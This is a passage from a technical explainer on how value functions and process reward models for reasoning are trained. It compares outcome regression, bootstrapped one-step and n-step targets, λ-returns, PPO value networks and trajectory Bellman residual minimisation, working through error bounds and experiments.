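Most of the theory concerns tasks without a fixed end, in which each step multiplies later rewards by a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1. A residual $k$ steps ahead is then weighted by $\gamma^k$, and the bound becomes $e(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=e/(1-\gamma)$. Here $1/(1-\gamma)$ replaces $H$, so for $\gamma=0.99$ the bound is $100e$. It goes back to *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (Williams and Baird, 1994), first circulated as a technical report in 1993.

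The same factor appears when each round of training fits the evaluator to targets from the round before. *Performance Bounds in Lp norm for Approximate Value Iteration* (Munos, 2007) gives a short proof that if every round misses its targets by at most $e$, the value error eventually settles at $e/(1-\gamma)$ or less. This result is a step towards a bound in the textbook *Neuro-Dynamic Programming* (Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis, 1996) on policies that act greedily on the scores.

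Munos's objection to these classical bounds is that they need a small error at every single prefix, whereas regression controls only an average. The 2007 paper therefore derives averaged versions, extending Munos's own work from 2003. For an evaluator trained on the policy's own solutions, an averaged version follows quickly from the residual sum. The square of an average is at most the average of the squares, and the square of a sum of $H$ terms is at most $H$ times the sum of their squares, so

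$$\mathbb{E}\,\Delta(s_t)^2\le H^2\cdot\frac1H\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\,b(s_k)^2.$$

The mean squared value error at any position is at most $H^2$ times the mean squared residual. If another policy had generated the data, the bound would also need a factor for how well the data cover the prefixes of interest.

### Small residuals and large errors

Suppose solutions have 100 steps and only the last step matters, so every prefix has the same true value, 0.3. An evaluator gives the problem a score of 0.8 and lowers the score by 0.005 at each step, reaching 0.305 at the last prefix. Every residual is 0.005, so the mean squared residual is only 0.000025, but the first score is off by 0.5. Its squared error of 0.25 is the maximum that the averaged bound allows.

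Suppose the policy always solves half the problems in a set and never solves the other half. An evaluator that returns 0.5 for every prefix gives no information about which problems the policy can solve. Each score equals the next one, so 99 of the 100 residuals are zero. The last residual compares the score with the result and is 0.5 in size. The mean squared residual is therefore 0.25/100 = 0.0025, while the mean squared value error is 0.25.

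| Evaluator, 100 steps | Mean squared residual | Mean squared value error |
|---|---|---|
| True value 0.3, score drifts from 0.8 to 0.305 | 0.000025 | 0.085 |
| True value 0 or 1, score always 0.5 | 0.0025 | 0.25 |
| True value 0.3, score 0.1 too high or too low at random | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The evaluator in the last row scores the same solutions as the one in the first row. Its errors have independent signs and each prefix has many possible next steps, so the errors after the next step average out and the residual equals the full error at the current prefix. Its mean squared residual is 400 times that of the drifting evaluator, but its mean squared value error is only about one-eighth as large.

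A low residual therefore does not guarantee that the values are accurate. Small value errors do keep residuals small, because each residual is the difference between one value error and an average of others. If every value error is at most $e$ in size, every residual is at most $2e$. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022) prove the discounted versions of both statements in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*. If the average absolute residual is 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma=0.99$, the average absolute value error can be anywhere from about 0.5 to 100. In a test on 1,000 consecutive steps of a simulated running robot, trained value functions came close to both ends of that range.

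A developer with complete solutions has a better check, which is to compare evaluators by their held-out loss against final results. This works even for evaluators trained on one-step targets, because the sampled differences $f(s_k)-f(s_{k+1})$ along a finished solution add up to $f(s_t)-R$, the quantity that outcome regression squares. For the drifting evaluator, it is enough to compare the average first score with the policy's success rate, since the score of 0.8 is far above the success rate of 30%.

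The check requires solutions that have a result. Fujimoto and colleagues prove that if a data set omits even one prefix that the policy could reach from a recorded one, then for any chosen error size, some value function has zero residual on all the recorded prefixes but an error of that size on at least one of them. In reasoning data, a solution cut off by a length limit could create such a gap. Unless the developer finishes the solution or counts it as a failure, any score matches all its one-step targets as long as every prefix gets the same one.

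### Training both scores at once

The most direct way to obtain consistent scores is to minimise the squared difference between neighbouring scores and let training move both of them. Reinforcement learning calls this Bellman residual minimisation. It has a flaw when the next step is random, because the squared difference contains more than the residual:

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl(f(s_t)-f(s_{t+1})\bigr)^2=\mathbb{E}\,b(s_t)^2+\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(f(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\bigr).$$

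*Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Jiang, 2019) points out that the last term wrongly penalises functions whose values vary with the random next state. This penalty is why training both scores in the earlier two-step chain gave a score of 0.405 to a prefix with no chance of success.

Suppose the first of 100 steps determines whether a solution will succeed or fail, and both outcomes are equally likely. The true value jumps from 0.5 to 1 or 0 at that step and stays there, for a total loss of 0.25. A score that moves towards the result in 100 equal increments of 0.005 has a total loss of only 0.0025. Training both scores produces this gradual change, so the score after the decisive step is 0.505 or 0.495. Along each solution, the residuals after the first step are 0.005 in size and all have the same sign, as in the drifting evaluator.

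The standard remedy, *double sampling*, uses two next steps drawn independently from the same prefix. If they lead to $s'$ and $s''$, the product

$$\bigl(f(s_t)-f(s')\bigr)\bigl(f(s_t)-f(s'')\bigr)$$

has the squared residual as its mean, because the random parts of the two factors are independent. The need for a second sample, which Leemon Baird described in 1995, is a serious obstacle when the data come from patients or physical machines, which nobody can return to an earlier state. A language model can continue the same prefix as often as a developer likes. One extra next step at each prefix of a ten-step solution costs ten steps of text, as much as one more solution, although the alternative last step also needs its answer checked. Chen and Jiang note that repeated samples from one state also allow learning under a weaker condition, that the model can represent the true value.

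Maillard, Munos and colleagues (2010) prove in *Finite-Sample Analysis of Bellman Residual Minimization* that, with double sampling and linear value functions, the estimation error in the squared residual shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, where $n$ is the number of samples. This is slower than the rate of roughly $1/n$ for ordinary least squares. The usual proof of the faster rate fails because the product of the two sampled residuals can be negative for individual samples, and the paper leaves open whether a faster rate is possible.

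Even when the residuals are exact, minimising their squares can also make accurate scores near the end worse, to reduce their mismatch with earlier scores that cannot be accurate. Suppose an evaluator cannot tell solvable from unsolvable problems until the last prefix, so it has to give all earlier prefixes the same score. In a two-step solution, the best starting score is 0.5, and the evaluator can give the last prefix its true value of 1 or 0. Minimising the squared residuals instead moves these later scores to 0.75 and 0.25. Scherrer (2010), in *Should one compute the Temporal Difference fix point*, describes this trade-off in general form, based on an example by Sutton and colleagues.

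Fujimoto and colleagues compared the approaches on five simulated robot tasks, using a million steps from the policy being evaluated. Both the simulator and the policy were deterministic, so the variance term was zero and double sampling would have changed nothing. Residual minimisation usually gave the smallest residuals but the largest value errors. On the humanoid task, its mean squared residual was 1.11, compared with 45.58 for training with frozen targets, but its value error was 6% of the average true value, compared with 2%. Smaller residuals did go with smaller value errors among value functions trained by the same method, so the residual was misleading mainly for comparing methods.

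### Freezing the target

When the next score is frozen, its variance does not depend on the score being trained, so it does not change which score minimizes the loss. Each round is an ordinary regression whose ideal answer is the average next score. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) calls this form of the procedure fitted-Q evaluation and treats it as the prototype of temporal-difference methods.

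The overall procedure is harder to monitor than a regression because the targets change between rounds. *A Generalized Projected Bellman Error* (2021) notes that temporal-difference learning does not follow the gradient of any known objective. Fujimoto and colleagues found that the frozen-target loss indicated value error no better than the residual did.

The evaluator that always returns 0.5 shows how such a loss can mislead. Suppose training starts from this evaluator, on problems that the policy always or never solves, and each round fits its targets perfectly. The first round corrects the score of the last prefix, and each later round corrects the prefix one step earlier. After 50 rounds, half the scores are exact and the mean squared value error has fallen from 0.25 to 0.125. But the mean squared residual is still 0.0025, because each chain always has exactly one step where the score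 changes from a wrong 0.5 to a correct 1 or 0. The residual stays at 0.0025 through round 99 and drops to zero in round 100.

A neural network shares its parameters between positions, so information about results may spread faster than one step per round, but it may also spread incorrectly. As Fujimoto and colleagues emphasise, frozen-target training depends on generalisation during training, because the targets come from prefixes that the network may not score well yet. Poor generalisation can therefore corrupt the targets, whereas it does not affect the labels in ordinary supervised learning.

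### When the evaluator can represent the truth but not the targets

For outcome regression, it was enough that the set $F$ of available scoring functions contained the true value function. With frozen targets the usual guarantees require more. For every function $f$ in $F$, the function that gives each prefix its average next score,

$$s\mapsto \mathbb{E}\bigl(f(s_{t+1})\mid s_t=s\bigr),$$

must also belong to $F$, with $R$ in place of the next score at the last step. This condition is *Bellman completeness*. The evaluator must be able to predict, before it reads the next step, what it would say on average after reading it. An evaluator that recognises arithmetic slips, for example, must also be able to estimate from the prefix alone how likely the policy is to make one.

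For an example of what can happen otherwise, consider ten-step solutions in which only the last step affects the outcome, and it succeeds with probability 0.5, so every prefix has value 0.5. Suppose the evaluator can choose between only two constants at each position, the correct one and one that is too high. The wrong constant is 0.501 at the last prefix, and its distance above 0.5 grows by a factor of 1.9 with each step back.

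Even with a million solutions, the observed success rate has about a one-in-six chance of exceeding 0.5005, in which case training picks 0.501 at the last prefix. One position earlier, the options are 0.5 and 0.5019, and training picks 0.5019 because it is closer to the target of 0.501. Training picks the wrong option in the same way at every position back to the start, where the score is 0.82. Outcome regression would choose correctly there because it would compare 0.5 and 0.82 directly with a success rate of about 0.5. Adding 0.501 to the options at every position would also prevent the growth, because training could then match its targets and the error would stay at 0.001.

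Removing all the wrong functions from the set would also make it complete. Chen and Jiang point out that adding functions to a set can never remove the true value function but can make the set incomplete, because each new function brings a new average that the set must also contain. A developer therefore cannot assume that a bigger evaluator is closer to completeness, though a very flexible one may come close.

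For linear evaluators, whose score is a weighted sum of fixed features, Scherrer shows exactly what freezing the target leaves out. The squared residual is the sum of two parts. The first is the squared distance between the score and the best approximation of its average next score that the features allow. The second is the squared distance between that approximation and the average next score itself, which measures how far completeness fails for this score. Frozen-target training reduces only the first part to zero, while residual minimisation reduces the sum.

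Residual minimisation therefore has a general guarantee that its value error is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the residual it achieves, multiplied by a factor that depends on how the data are distributed. Frozen targets have no such guarantee for arbitrary data. In Scherrer's example with two states and one feature, the frozen-target solution goes to infinity as the discount factor approaches 5/6, while the error of residual minimisation stays bounded.

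That example weights the two states equally, even though the process moves to the second state and never leaves it. If the data instead follow the policy's own long-run distribution, the frozen-target solution has an error of at most $1/\sqrt{1-\gamma^2}$ times that of the best linear approximation, which is about 7 for $\gamma=0.99$. Under the same conditions, the argument that Maillard and colleagues use for residual minimisation gives a factor of $(1+\gamma)/(1-\gamma)=199$. If the features can represent the true value exactly, both methods find it with unlimited data, even without completeness. Both factors apply to endless discounted processes and linear evaluators, so they are only a rough guide to a neural network scoring 100-step solutions, but they suggest that frozen targets are safest when the evaluated policy also generated the data.

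Scherrer also compared the methods on random chains of 2 to 30 states, with the expectations calculated exactly. Frozen targets gave more accurate values in most cases, but their errors in the other cases were large enough to make residual minimisation better on average. The simulations drew the weights of the states at random, which made them a harder test for frozen targets than the policy's own data would have been. Calculating the expectations exactly also meant that residual minimisation did not need double sampling.

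### Why sampling error need not grow with H

The factor $H$ in the bound is the worst case over all sets of residuals. When the residuals come from limited data, whether this factor is realistic depends on how noisy the one-step targets are.

If the next score is accurate, the noise in a one-step target is the change in value caused by the next step. The law of total variance says that the uncertainty about the result at a prefix equals the variance of the next value plus the average uncertainty that remains after the step. Applying this at every step gives

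$$\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{Var}\bigl(V(s_{t+1})\mid s_t\bigr)=\mathbb{E}\bigl[V(s_0)(1-V(s_0))\bigr]\le\frac14,$$

with $V(s_H)=R$. Li (2025), in *The Variance of Thought*, proves the same decomposition for language models, with single tokens as the steps. The total noise is fixed by how uncertain the result was at the start, so longer solutions only divide it into smaller portions. With 100 steps, the average variance of a one-step target is at most 0.0025, a standard deviation of 0.05. A final result used as the target can have a variance of 0.25 at every position.

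Suppose for simplicity that each position has its own regression with $d$ adjustable parameters. Its mean squared sampling error is then roughly $d/n$ times the variance of its target. There are three ways to add up the errors:

- If every target were as noisy as a final result can be and all the errors had the same sign, the typical error at the start could reach $H\sqrt{d/(4n)}$.
- With the true variances, which sum to at most 1/4, errors of the same sign add up to at most $\sqrt{H}\sqrt{d/(4n)}$.
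- If the errors are also uncorrelated, their variances add and the limit is $\sqrt{d/(4n)}$, with no horizon factor.

For 100 steps, the multipliers are 100, 10 and 1. The calculation assumes that each regression can represent its target. It also assumes that the later scores are already fairly accurate, because otherwise the targets vary more than the true values.

The chain in which one mistake is fatal illustrates the difference. A developer has 1,000 ten-step solutions to one problem, with 90% accuracy per step, and fits a separate score for the error-free prefix at each position. Prefixes with a mistake get a score of 0. The fitted starting score is the product of the ten estimated step accuracies. The estimate for the last step is the least precise, with a typical residual of 0.015, because only about 387 solutions are still free of errors before it.

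Multiplying that by ten gives a bound of 0.15. If all ten residuals have the same sign, weighting each by the probability of reaching its prefix gives a more careful total of 0.047. The actual standard error is only 0.015, because the errors in the ten estimates are uncorrelated. The product of the ten estimated accuracies is the fraction of solutions that ended correctly, so outcome regression would give the same starting score with the same error.

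A network that shares parameters between positions will probably fall between the last two cases in the list, because misjudging one type of step can affect the scores at many positions. Training on more solutions would still reduce this error, but not a systematic residual, such as one caused by an evaluator that cannot represent its targets or by training that stopped before the results had spread back to the start. A systematic residual of 0.005 in the same direction at each of 100 steps leaves the first score off by 0.5.

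### Targets that take the best next step

Some methods use the highest score among several possible next steps as the target, instead of the score of the step the policy wrote. Even without errors, the learned score then describes a policy that always takes the best step, so it is higher than $V$ for the completing policy. Errors raise it further, because taking the maximum favours overrated steps, as guided search does.

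Suppose five candidate steps all have a true value of 0.3, and their scores have independent, normally distributed errors with mean zero and a standard deviation of 0.05. The mean of the five scores is unbiased, but the highest score is too high by 0.058 on average. If the evaluator is trained to predict that highest score for the preceding prefix, its score for the prefix includes the same excess, and taking the maximum one step earlier adds another 0.058. With new independent errors at every position, ten steps raise the starting score from 0.3 to about 0.88. Taking the maximum turns random errors into residuals of one sign, so the full factor $H$ applies.

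Gaps in the data make this worse. Partial coverage can lead to unrealistically high values for rare or unseen actions, according to *A Tutorial* (2025), an introduction to the theory of learning from fixed data sets. Taking a maximum will select such actions whenever they are among the candidates. The tutorial's remedy is pessimism, which means lowering the estimates for actions with little data. The maximum also changes the completeness condition, since the evaluator must now be able to represent the maximum of its next scores. An evaluator meant to estimate the completing policy's own chance of success does not need a maximum, and averaging over the steps that the policy writes avoids this source of bias.

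## When next-step targets add information, and targets in between

One-step targets are less noisy than final results, but that alone does not make the scores more accurate. The benefit depends on whether solutions that begin differently can later reach the same state. In reasoning data they never do, because the state is a prefix containing the problem and every step written so far. Once two solutions differ in one step, all their later prefixes differ too, so the prefixes for each problem form a tree.

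### Identical estimates from a lookup table

Suppose the evaluator is a lookup table with a separate score for every prefix in the data. Four solutions pass through prefix A. Three of them continue to B and end with results 1, 1 and 0. The fourth continues to C and ends with 0. Outcome regression averages the four results and gives A a score of 0.5. The one-step method first gives B a score of 2/3 and C a score of 0, then averages these according to how often each followed A:

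$$\tfrac34\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac14\cdot 0=0.5.$$

The two methods always agree in a tree. Let $n(s)$ be the number of solutions that pass through prefix $s$, and $k(s)$ the number of those that end correctly. Every solution that reaches B has passed through A, so the counts for the next prefixes add up to the counts for A:

$$\sum_{B}\frac{n(B)}{n(A)}\cdot\frac{k(B)}{n(B)}=\frac{\sum_B k(B)}{n(A)}=\frac{k(A)}{n(A)}.$$

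Once training has carried the results back to the start, both tables have the same values and the same errors. Any difference between the methods must then come from unfinished training or from a network treating different prefixes as alike.

Suppose another problem in the data has a prefix B′ that resembles B, and the three solutions through it end with 1, 0 and 0. If the network cannot distinguish B from B′, it gives both prefixes the average of their six results, 1/2. The one-step score for A then falls to 3/4 × 1/2 = 0.375. Outcome regression still gives A 0.5, because the results from B′ are not part of A's target.

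If B and B′ have the same true value, the lower score for A is the better estimate, because the score for B now uses six results instead of three. If their true values are 2/3 and 1/3, the change introduces a bias. More data in the same proportions would leave the score for A at 0.375, although its true value is 0.5.

The more data there is, the closer the two prefixes' values must be for pooling to help. Suppose B has a true value of 0.5 and the same number of solutions pass through each prefix. With three solutions per prefix, pooling reduces the expected squared error of B's score if the two true values differ by less than 0.5. With 300 per prefix, they must differ by less than 0.04.

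A network trained on final results also pools prefixes, but when it fits A, it uses only A's similarity to other prefixes. One-step targets also use similarities between later prefixes. For example, a word problem about trains and one about water tanks may reduce to the same quadratic equation after a few steps. Their openings look different, so outcome regression may learn little about one from the results of the other. Their later prefixes require the same remaining work, so a network can use results from both problems to score those prefixes. One-step targets then carry that shared estimate back to both openings.

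However, one of the two derivations may have reached its equation through a sign error. A network that relied mainly on the latest equation would overrate this derivation, and one-step targets would spread the overestimate to its earlier prefixes.

### When paths cross

Cheikhi and Russo (2023), in *On the Statistical Benefits of Temporal Difference Learning*, calculate the benefit exactly for lookup tables in processes whose states can recur. For a state $s$ and a later state $s'$, they take the fraction of all visits to $s'$ that come after a visit to $s$. They average this fraction over the later states, with more weight on states that often follow $s$ and on those where the next move is very uncertain. The resulting number $C(s)$ is the ratio of the two methods' errors when there is plenty of data:

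$$\frac{\text{mean squared error with one-step targets}}{\text{mean squared error with final results}}\longrightarrow C(s).$$

If only a tenth of the visits to each important later state come through $s$, one-step targets reduce the squared error roughly tenfold. In a tree, every visit to a later prefix comes through the earlier one, so $C(s)=1$ and one-step targets provide no benefit.

Their main example is a shop that tests 100 designs for a web page, all leading to the same checkout page. Suppose the shop shows each design to 1,000 visitors, 10% click through to the checkout, and 5% of those buy. Each design then produces about five sales, so a direct estimate of its sales rate has a standard error of about 45% of the rate. The one-step method multiplies the design's own click rate by a purchase rate estimated from all 10,000 checkout visits, which reduces the standard error to about 10%.

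Sharing one purchase rate across designs works only if the design does not affect what visitors do at the checkout. If it does, the shared rate is wrong for individual designs. The shop can avoid this bias by including each visitor's design in the checkout state, but then no two designs share a state and the benefit of sharing disappears. A text prefix is the extreme case of such a state, because it records the entire past. Cheikhi and Russo leave open how to balance the bias against the benefit when learning a representation from data.

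The gain can be even larger for the difference in value between two states. In a simulated process with five states at each of about 120 stages, one-step targets reduced squared error about fivefold for values and up to a hundredfold for differences. When paths from two states meet, the scores of both states use the same estimate for the meeting point, so its error cancels in the difference.

Their process gives a random reward at every step, so the noise in the total reward grows with the horizon. The result of a reasoning chain is either 0 or 1, so its variance is at most 1/4 and the gain would not keep growing with length in the same way. Two candidate next steps from the same prefix also never lead to the same later prefix, so the errors can cancel only if the network gives their continuations similar scores.

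### A test on partial maths solutions

*Incremental Sequence Classification with Temporal Consistency* (Maystre, Barello and colleagues, 2025) applies the idea to classifiers that predict after every token. Its theory adapts Cheikhi and Russo's result to a process with several layers of $W$ states. Each state leads to every state in the next layer with equal probability, and a fair coin decides the result at the end. For a state in the first layer, the squared error with one-step targets is $1/W$ of the squared error with final results. The one-step estimate draws on nearly all the runs in the data, while the estimate from final results uses only the $1/W$ of runs that started in that state.

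According to the paper, this theory no longer strictly applies to language models but is still a helpful intuition. The tree argument gives a stronger reason for caution, because without generalisation the improvement on text prefixes would be exactly zero. The experiments therefore test whether the similarities a network learns between prefixes are good enough to help.

Fine-tuning a 125-million-parameter model with targets that mixed later predictions with the true label usually helped on four text-classification data sets. For medical abstracts, accuracy rose from 30.5% to 33.7% after four tokens and from 81.1% to 81.8% on full texts. For newsgroup posts, accuracy after four tokens rose from 27.7% to 33.4%, but accuracy on full texts fell slightly, from 89.0% to 88.5%.

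The maths test used GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A model with half a billion parameters wrote 32 solutions to each of 7,473 training problems. The team kept one correct and one incorrect solution per problem and trained verifiers to predict which solutions would turn out correct. After only eight tokens, the verifier with mixed targets ranked a correct solution above an incorrect one almost 70% of the time, clearly more often than the verifier trained only on final results.

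The result is more informative because every training problem had one correct and one incorrect solution, so the verifier could not learn which problems were harder and had to use the solution text. Balancing also means the verifier's ideal score is not the policy's chance of success, and the ranking test does not measure value error.

Maystre and colleagues also used the verifier to save computation. They started $2N$ solutions, stopped the worse half after ten tokens, and chose the best of the $N$ that they finished. At equal accuracy, this approach used 23% to 33% fewer tokens than ordinary best-of-$N$ and majority voting. Both of those methods finish every solution they start, so the saving reflects both early stopping and the new training targets.

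### Looking several steps ahead

A developer does not have to choose between the next score and the final result. An *n-step target* uses the score $n$ steps later, or the result if the solution ends before then:

$$f(s_t)\leftarrow \bar f(s_{t+n}),\qquad\text{or } R\ \text{ if } t+n\ge H.$$

The result then reaches the first prefix through about $H/n$ bootstrapped links instead of $H$. In the earlier example of 100 steps with a systematic residual of 0.005, ten-step targets reduce the error at the first prefix from 0.5 to 0.05. Each training round also carries results back ten steps instead of one.

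An $n$-step target is noisier than a next-step target. If the later scores are accurate, its variance is the sum of the variances of the $n$ steps it covers, so in the same example the limit on its average variance rises from 0.0025 to 0.025. The extra noise matters less than this increase suggests, because sampling errors also add up over fewer links. Training process reward models in TDRM also required choosing $n$.

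The *λ-return* mixes all the possible lookaheads, with weights that shrink by a factor λ for each further step. It is easiest to calculate backwards from the end:

$$G_t=(1-\lambda)\,\bar f(s_{t+1})+\lambda\,G_{t+1},\qquad G_H=R.$$

Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the one-step target, and setting $\lambda=1$ gives outcome regression. For values between 0 and 1, the target has a lookahead of about $1/(1-\lambda)$ steps, which is 20 steps for $\lambda=0.95$.

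The same recursion shows how systematic errors accumulate. Suppose that training misses every target by $e$, always in the same direction. If $G_{t+1}$ is wrong by $g$, then the score $f(s_{t+1})$ is wrong by $g+e$, and $G_t$ is wrong by

$$(1-\lambda)(g+e)+\lambda g=g+(1-\lambda)e.$$

The target's error therefore grows by $(1-\lambda)e$ with each step back from the end, and the error of the first score is

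$$e\,\bigl(1+(H-1)(1-\lambda)\bigr).$$

| λ | Weight of the result in the first target, H = 100 | Error of the first score, H = 100 | Error of the first score, H = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100e | 10,000e |
| 0.8 | below 0.000001 | 21e | 2,001e |
| 0.95 | 0.006 | 6e | 501e |
| 0.99 | 0.37 | 2e | 101e |
| 1 | 1 | e | e |

A value of λ that is safe for a solution with 100 reasoning steps can therefore be risky for a solution with 10,000 tokens. These multipliers describe the worst case, and scores between 0 and 1 cannot be off by more than 1.

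### Accumulated bias on a combination lock

*Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2025) tested whether such accumulation happens in trained networks. Its simplest task resembles a combination lock. In each of $H$ ordered states, the agent chooses between two actions. The correct one moves it forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the start. The agent loses one point per step until it reaches the end. The correct actions were assigned at random, so the network had to memorise them all.

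The team trained a standard value-learning method with 1-step and with 64-step targets, on locks of 256 to 4,096 states. On the longest lock, 64-step targets reduce the number of links from 4,096 to 64. The two versions had similar errors against their own training targets, but the 1-step version had much larger errors against the true values, and its performance fell faster as the lock grew longer. Its errors also increased with distance from the end. Bigger networks, lower learning rates and slower updates of the frozen copy helped little or not at all.

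This is good evidence that small errors can add up, because the data covered all the states evenly, so missing data cannot explain the result. But the task is harder than evaluating partial solutions in two ways. The method learns the value of the best action by taking a maximum, which turns random errors into upward ones. The total cost can also reach the thousands, while a reasoning value stays between 0 and 1.

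The larger experiments used simulated robots and up to a billion recorded transitions. Several standard methods stopped improving well below full success, and 64-step or similar multi-step targets helped on many of the tasks without any change to the network. Park and colleagues point out that these targets assume the recorded behaviour is nearly optimal over short stretches. That assumption matters for learning the best policy's value, but it isn't needed for evaluating the policy that generated the data, since the recorded steps already come from that policy.

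### Why long-reasoning systems train on the result

The same question arises in reinforcement learning with PPO, whose value network scores every token of a solution. PPO uses λ both to set the value network's training targets and to calculate the advantages that update the language model. Implementations commonly set λ to 0.95 in both places, a convention carried over from work on games and simulated robots.

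Yuan, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?*, found that this set-up failed on long chains of thought. The model's answers became much shorter and its accuracy fell. Their proposed fix, VC-PPO, trains the value network on final results before reinforcement learning begins, and sets λ to 1 for the network's targets while keeping a lower λ for the advantages. Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *VAPO*, adopted both changes and added several others.

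Both papers justify their choice of λ by the weight it gives the final reward. At λ = 0.95, a token 100 places before the end receives the reward with a weight of 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.006. Information about the result may still reach that token, because the other 99.4% of the target consists of later scores, which can contain what the network has learned about the result. Maystre and colleagues also used λ = 0.95 for medical abstracts. In an abstract of median length, the label's weight in the target after four tokens was about one in a million, yet accuracy at that point improved. A small weight is harmful when the later scores are wrong and training is too short to correct them.

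The later scores were probably wrong in PPO. Developers usually start the value network from a reward model trained to score only complete answers. Yuan and colleagues found that such a network gives early prefixes low scores simply because they are incomplete.

Both teams removed parts of their methods and measured the accuracy of a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME, a competition for strong high-school students:

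| Method | VC-PPO experiment (%) | VAPO experiment (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method without prior training of the value network | – | 11 |
| Full method without separate values of λ | 29.4 | 33 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |

The 29.4% in the VC-PPO experiment may not measure the effect of the value network's λ. Another test kept that λ at 1 and varied only the λ for advantages. Its run with both at 1 also scored 29.4%, and the two runs had identical scores on a science benchmark. If "without separate values" meant setting both to 1, the drop of 12.5 points came from changing the λ for advantages. The 27-point drop in the VAPO experiment is better evidence of the value network λ's effect, since Yue and colleagues attribute it to the decay of the reward signal. Training the value network beforehand had an even larger effect. Neither experiment measured how far the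 value network's scores were from the true values.

A lower λ is less risky for advantages than for training targets. An advantage compares the current score with a weighted average of later scores and the result. If no score is off by more than $d$, that average is off by at most $d$, because it does not feed back into the value network's training. In the VC-PPO tests, λ = 0.95 and 0.99 for advantages gave 41.3% and 41.9%, compared with 29.4% at λ = 1. VAPO raises this λ for longer solutions, to 0.98 at 1,000 tokens and 0.998 at 10,000. Removing this feature reduced accuracy from 60% to 45%.

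Later work mostly agrees about the value network. *Best Practice Critic Optimization* (2026) notes that a smaller λ makes advantages more sensitive to the network's errors, and *Le Critique* (2026) advises against a lower λ in general for language models. *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of VAPO* (2025) comes closest to objecting, warning that final results are noisy targets over long horizons because noise accumulates from many rewards and transitions. With a single result of 0 or 1, however, the noise does not keep growing with length.

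*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows how the balance changes with the amount of data. It compares PPO with GRPO, which has no value network and instead measures each solution's result against the average for the same problem. PPO's value networks always learned from final results, and only the λ for advantages varied. On maths problems, PPO generally did better with small batches. GRPO overtook the version of PPO that relied most on the value network at batches of about 1,000 solutions, but it only drew level with the versions that relied on the network less.

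Larger batches average out noise but leave bias unchanged, which explains this pattern. The value networks also received reference answers that the language model did not, so they were probably more accurate than an ordinary evaluator. The study does not compare training targets for the value networks, but by the same reasoning, bootstrapped targets are probably most useful when results are scarce.

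### Adding up the residuals before squaring

*Trajectory Bellman residual minimisation* (TBRM) adds up the differences between neighbouring scores over the whole solution and squares the total, instead of squaring each difference. This would do little for an ordinary evaluator, because the total is just $f(s_0)-R$, so training would fit only the score of the bare problem.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, avoid this by training the language model itself. They treat its *logits*, the raw numbers from which it calculates the probabilities of possible next tokens, as the values of those tokens. The aim is to earn a high reward without moving too far from a reference model, and a parameter β sets the strength of that restraint. The value of a prefix is

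$$V_\theta(s)=\log\sum_a \exp\bigl(\mathrm{logit}_\theta(s,a)\bigr),$$

and the log-probability of a token is its logit minus this value. The residual for one token is then

$$V_\theta(s_t)+\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}-V_\theta(s_{t+1}),$$

with $R/\beta$ in place of the next value at the last token. Adding these up cancels the intermediate values but keeps the probability of every token:

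$$L_{\text{TBRM}}=\mathbb{E}\left(V_\theta(s_0)-\frac{R}{\beta}+\sum_{t=0}^{H-1}\log\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a_t\mid s_t)}\right)^2.$$

Like outcome regression, TBRM compares each solution directly with its checked result. It needs no frozen copy, and its guarantee requires that the model can represent the optimal values, but not Bellman completeness. Like residual minimisation, it uses the relation between neighbouring values and trains all of them at once. It does not need double sampling, because appending a token has only one possible outcome and the logits give the sum over all next tokens exactly. At the optimum, the loss is zero for every solution, not just on average.

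It learns the values of the best policy under the restraint, which are not the values a process reward model needs. Here $\exp V(s)$ is the average of $\exp(R/\beta)$ over the reference model's completions. If those completions succeed with probability $p$, and β is 0.002 as in the experiments, the value is almost exactly $500+\log p$. On the reward's scale, that is 0.9998 for $p=0.9$ and 0.986 for $p=0.001$.

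In principle, the chance of success is still recoverable. For the ideal policy, the log-ratios up to a prefix sum to $\log\bigl(p(s_t)/p(s_0)\bigr)$, so they measure how much the steps so far have changed the reference model's chance of success. This does not establish how closely a trained model would match the ideal policy.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues prove a bound on how far the trained policy's performance falls short of the optimum. If training minimises the loss exactly, the shortfall is at most of order

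$$\sqrt{\frac{C\,H^3 d}{n}}$$

up to logarithmic factors, where $d$ measures the size of the model, $n$ is the number of solutions and $C$ describes how well the data cover the relevant prefixes. Keeping the bound constant when solutions become twice as long therefore takes about eight times as many of them. The important point is that the dependence on length is polynomial. Because TBRM squares a quantity that spans the whole solution, one might expect a penalty that multiplies at every token and grows exponentially. The proof avoids this by simplifying and sharpening an argument by Jia and colleagues.

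The experiments compared TBRM with PPO and GRPO on about 17,400 training problems. The table gives the average accuracy over six maths benchmarks, with the number of solutions sampled per problem in each training step:

| Model | Before training | PPO, 1 solution | TBRM, 1 solution | GRPO, 4 solutions | TBRM, 4 solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 23.8 | 32.9 | 33.8 | 34.6 | 35.3 |
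| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 25.8 | 41.9 | 42.9 | 44.1 | 45.4 |

TBRM was about one point better than the comparable method in each case, though not on every benchmark. With one solution per problem, it also used a third less memory than PPO on the larger model, mainly because it has no value network. The results show that a loss at the level of whole solutions can train a good policy, but the experiments did not compare the accuracy of intermediate scores. The training data were fresh solutions from the current model, each at most 2,048 tokens long, so the experiments did not test the guarantee for data from other policies or the effect of the horizon.

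## Experiments that train evaluators with both kinds of target

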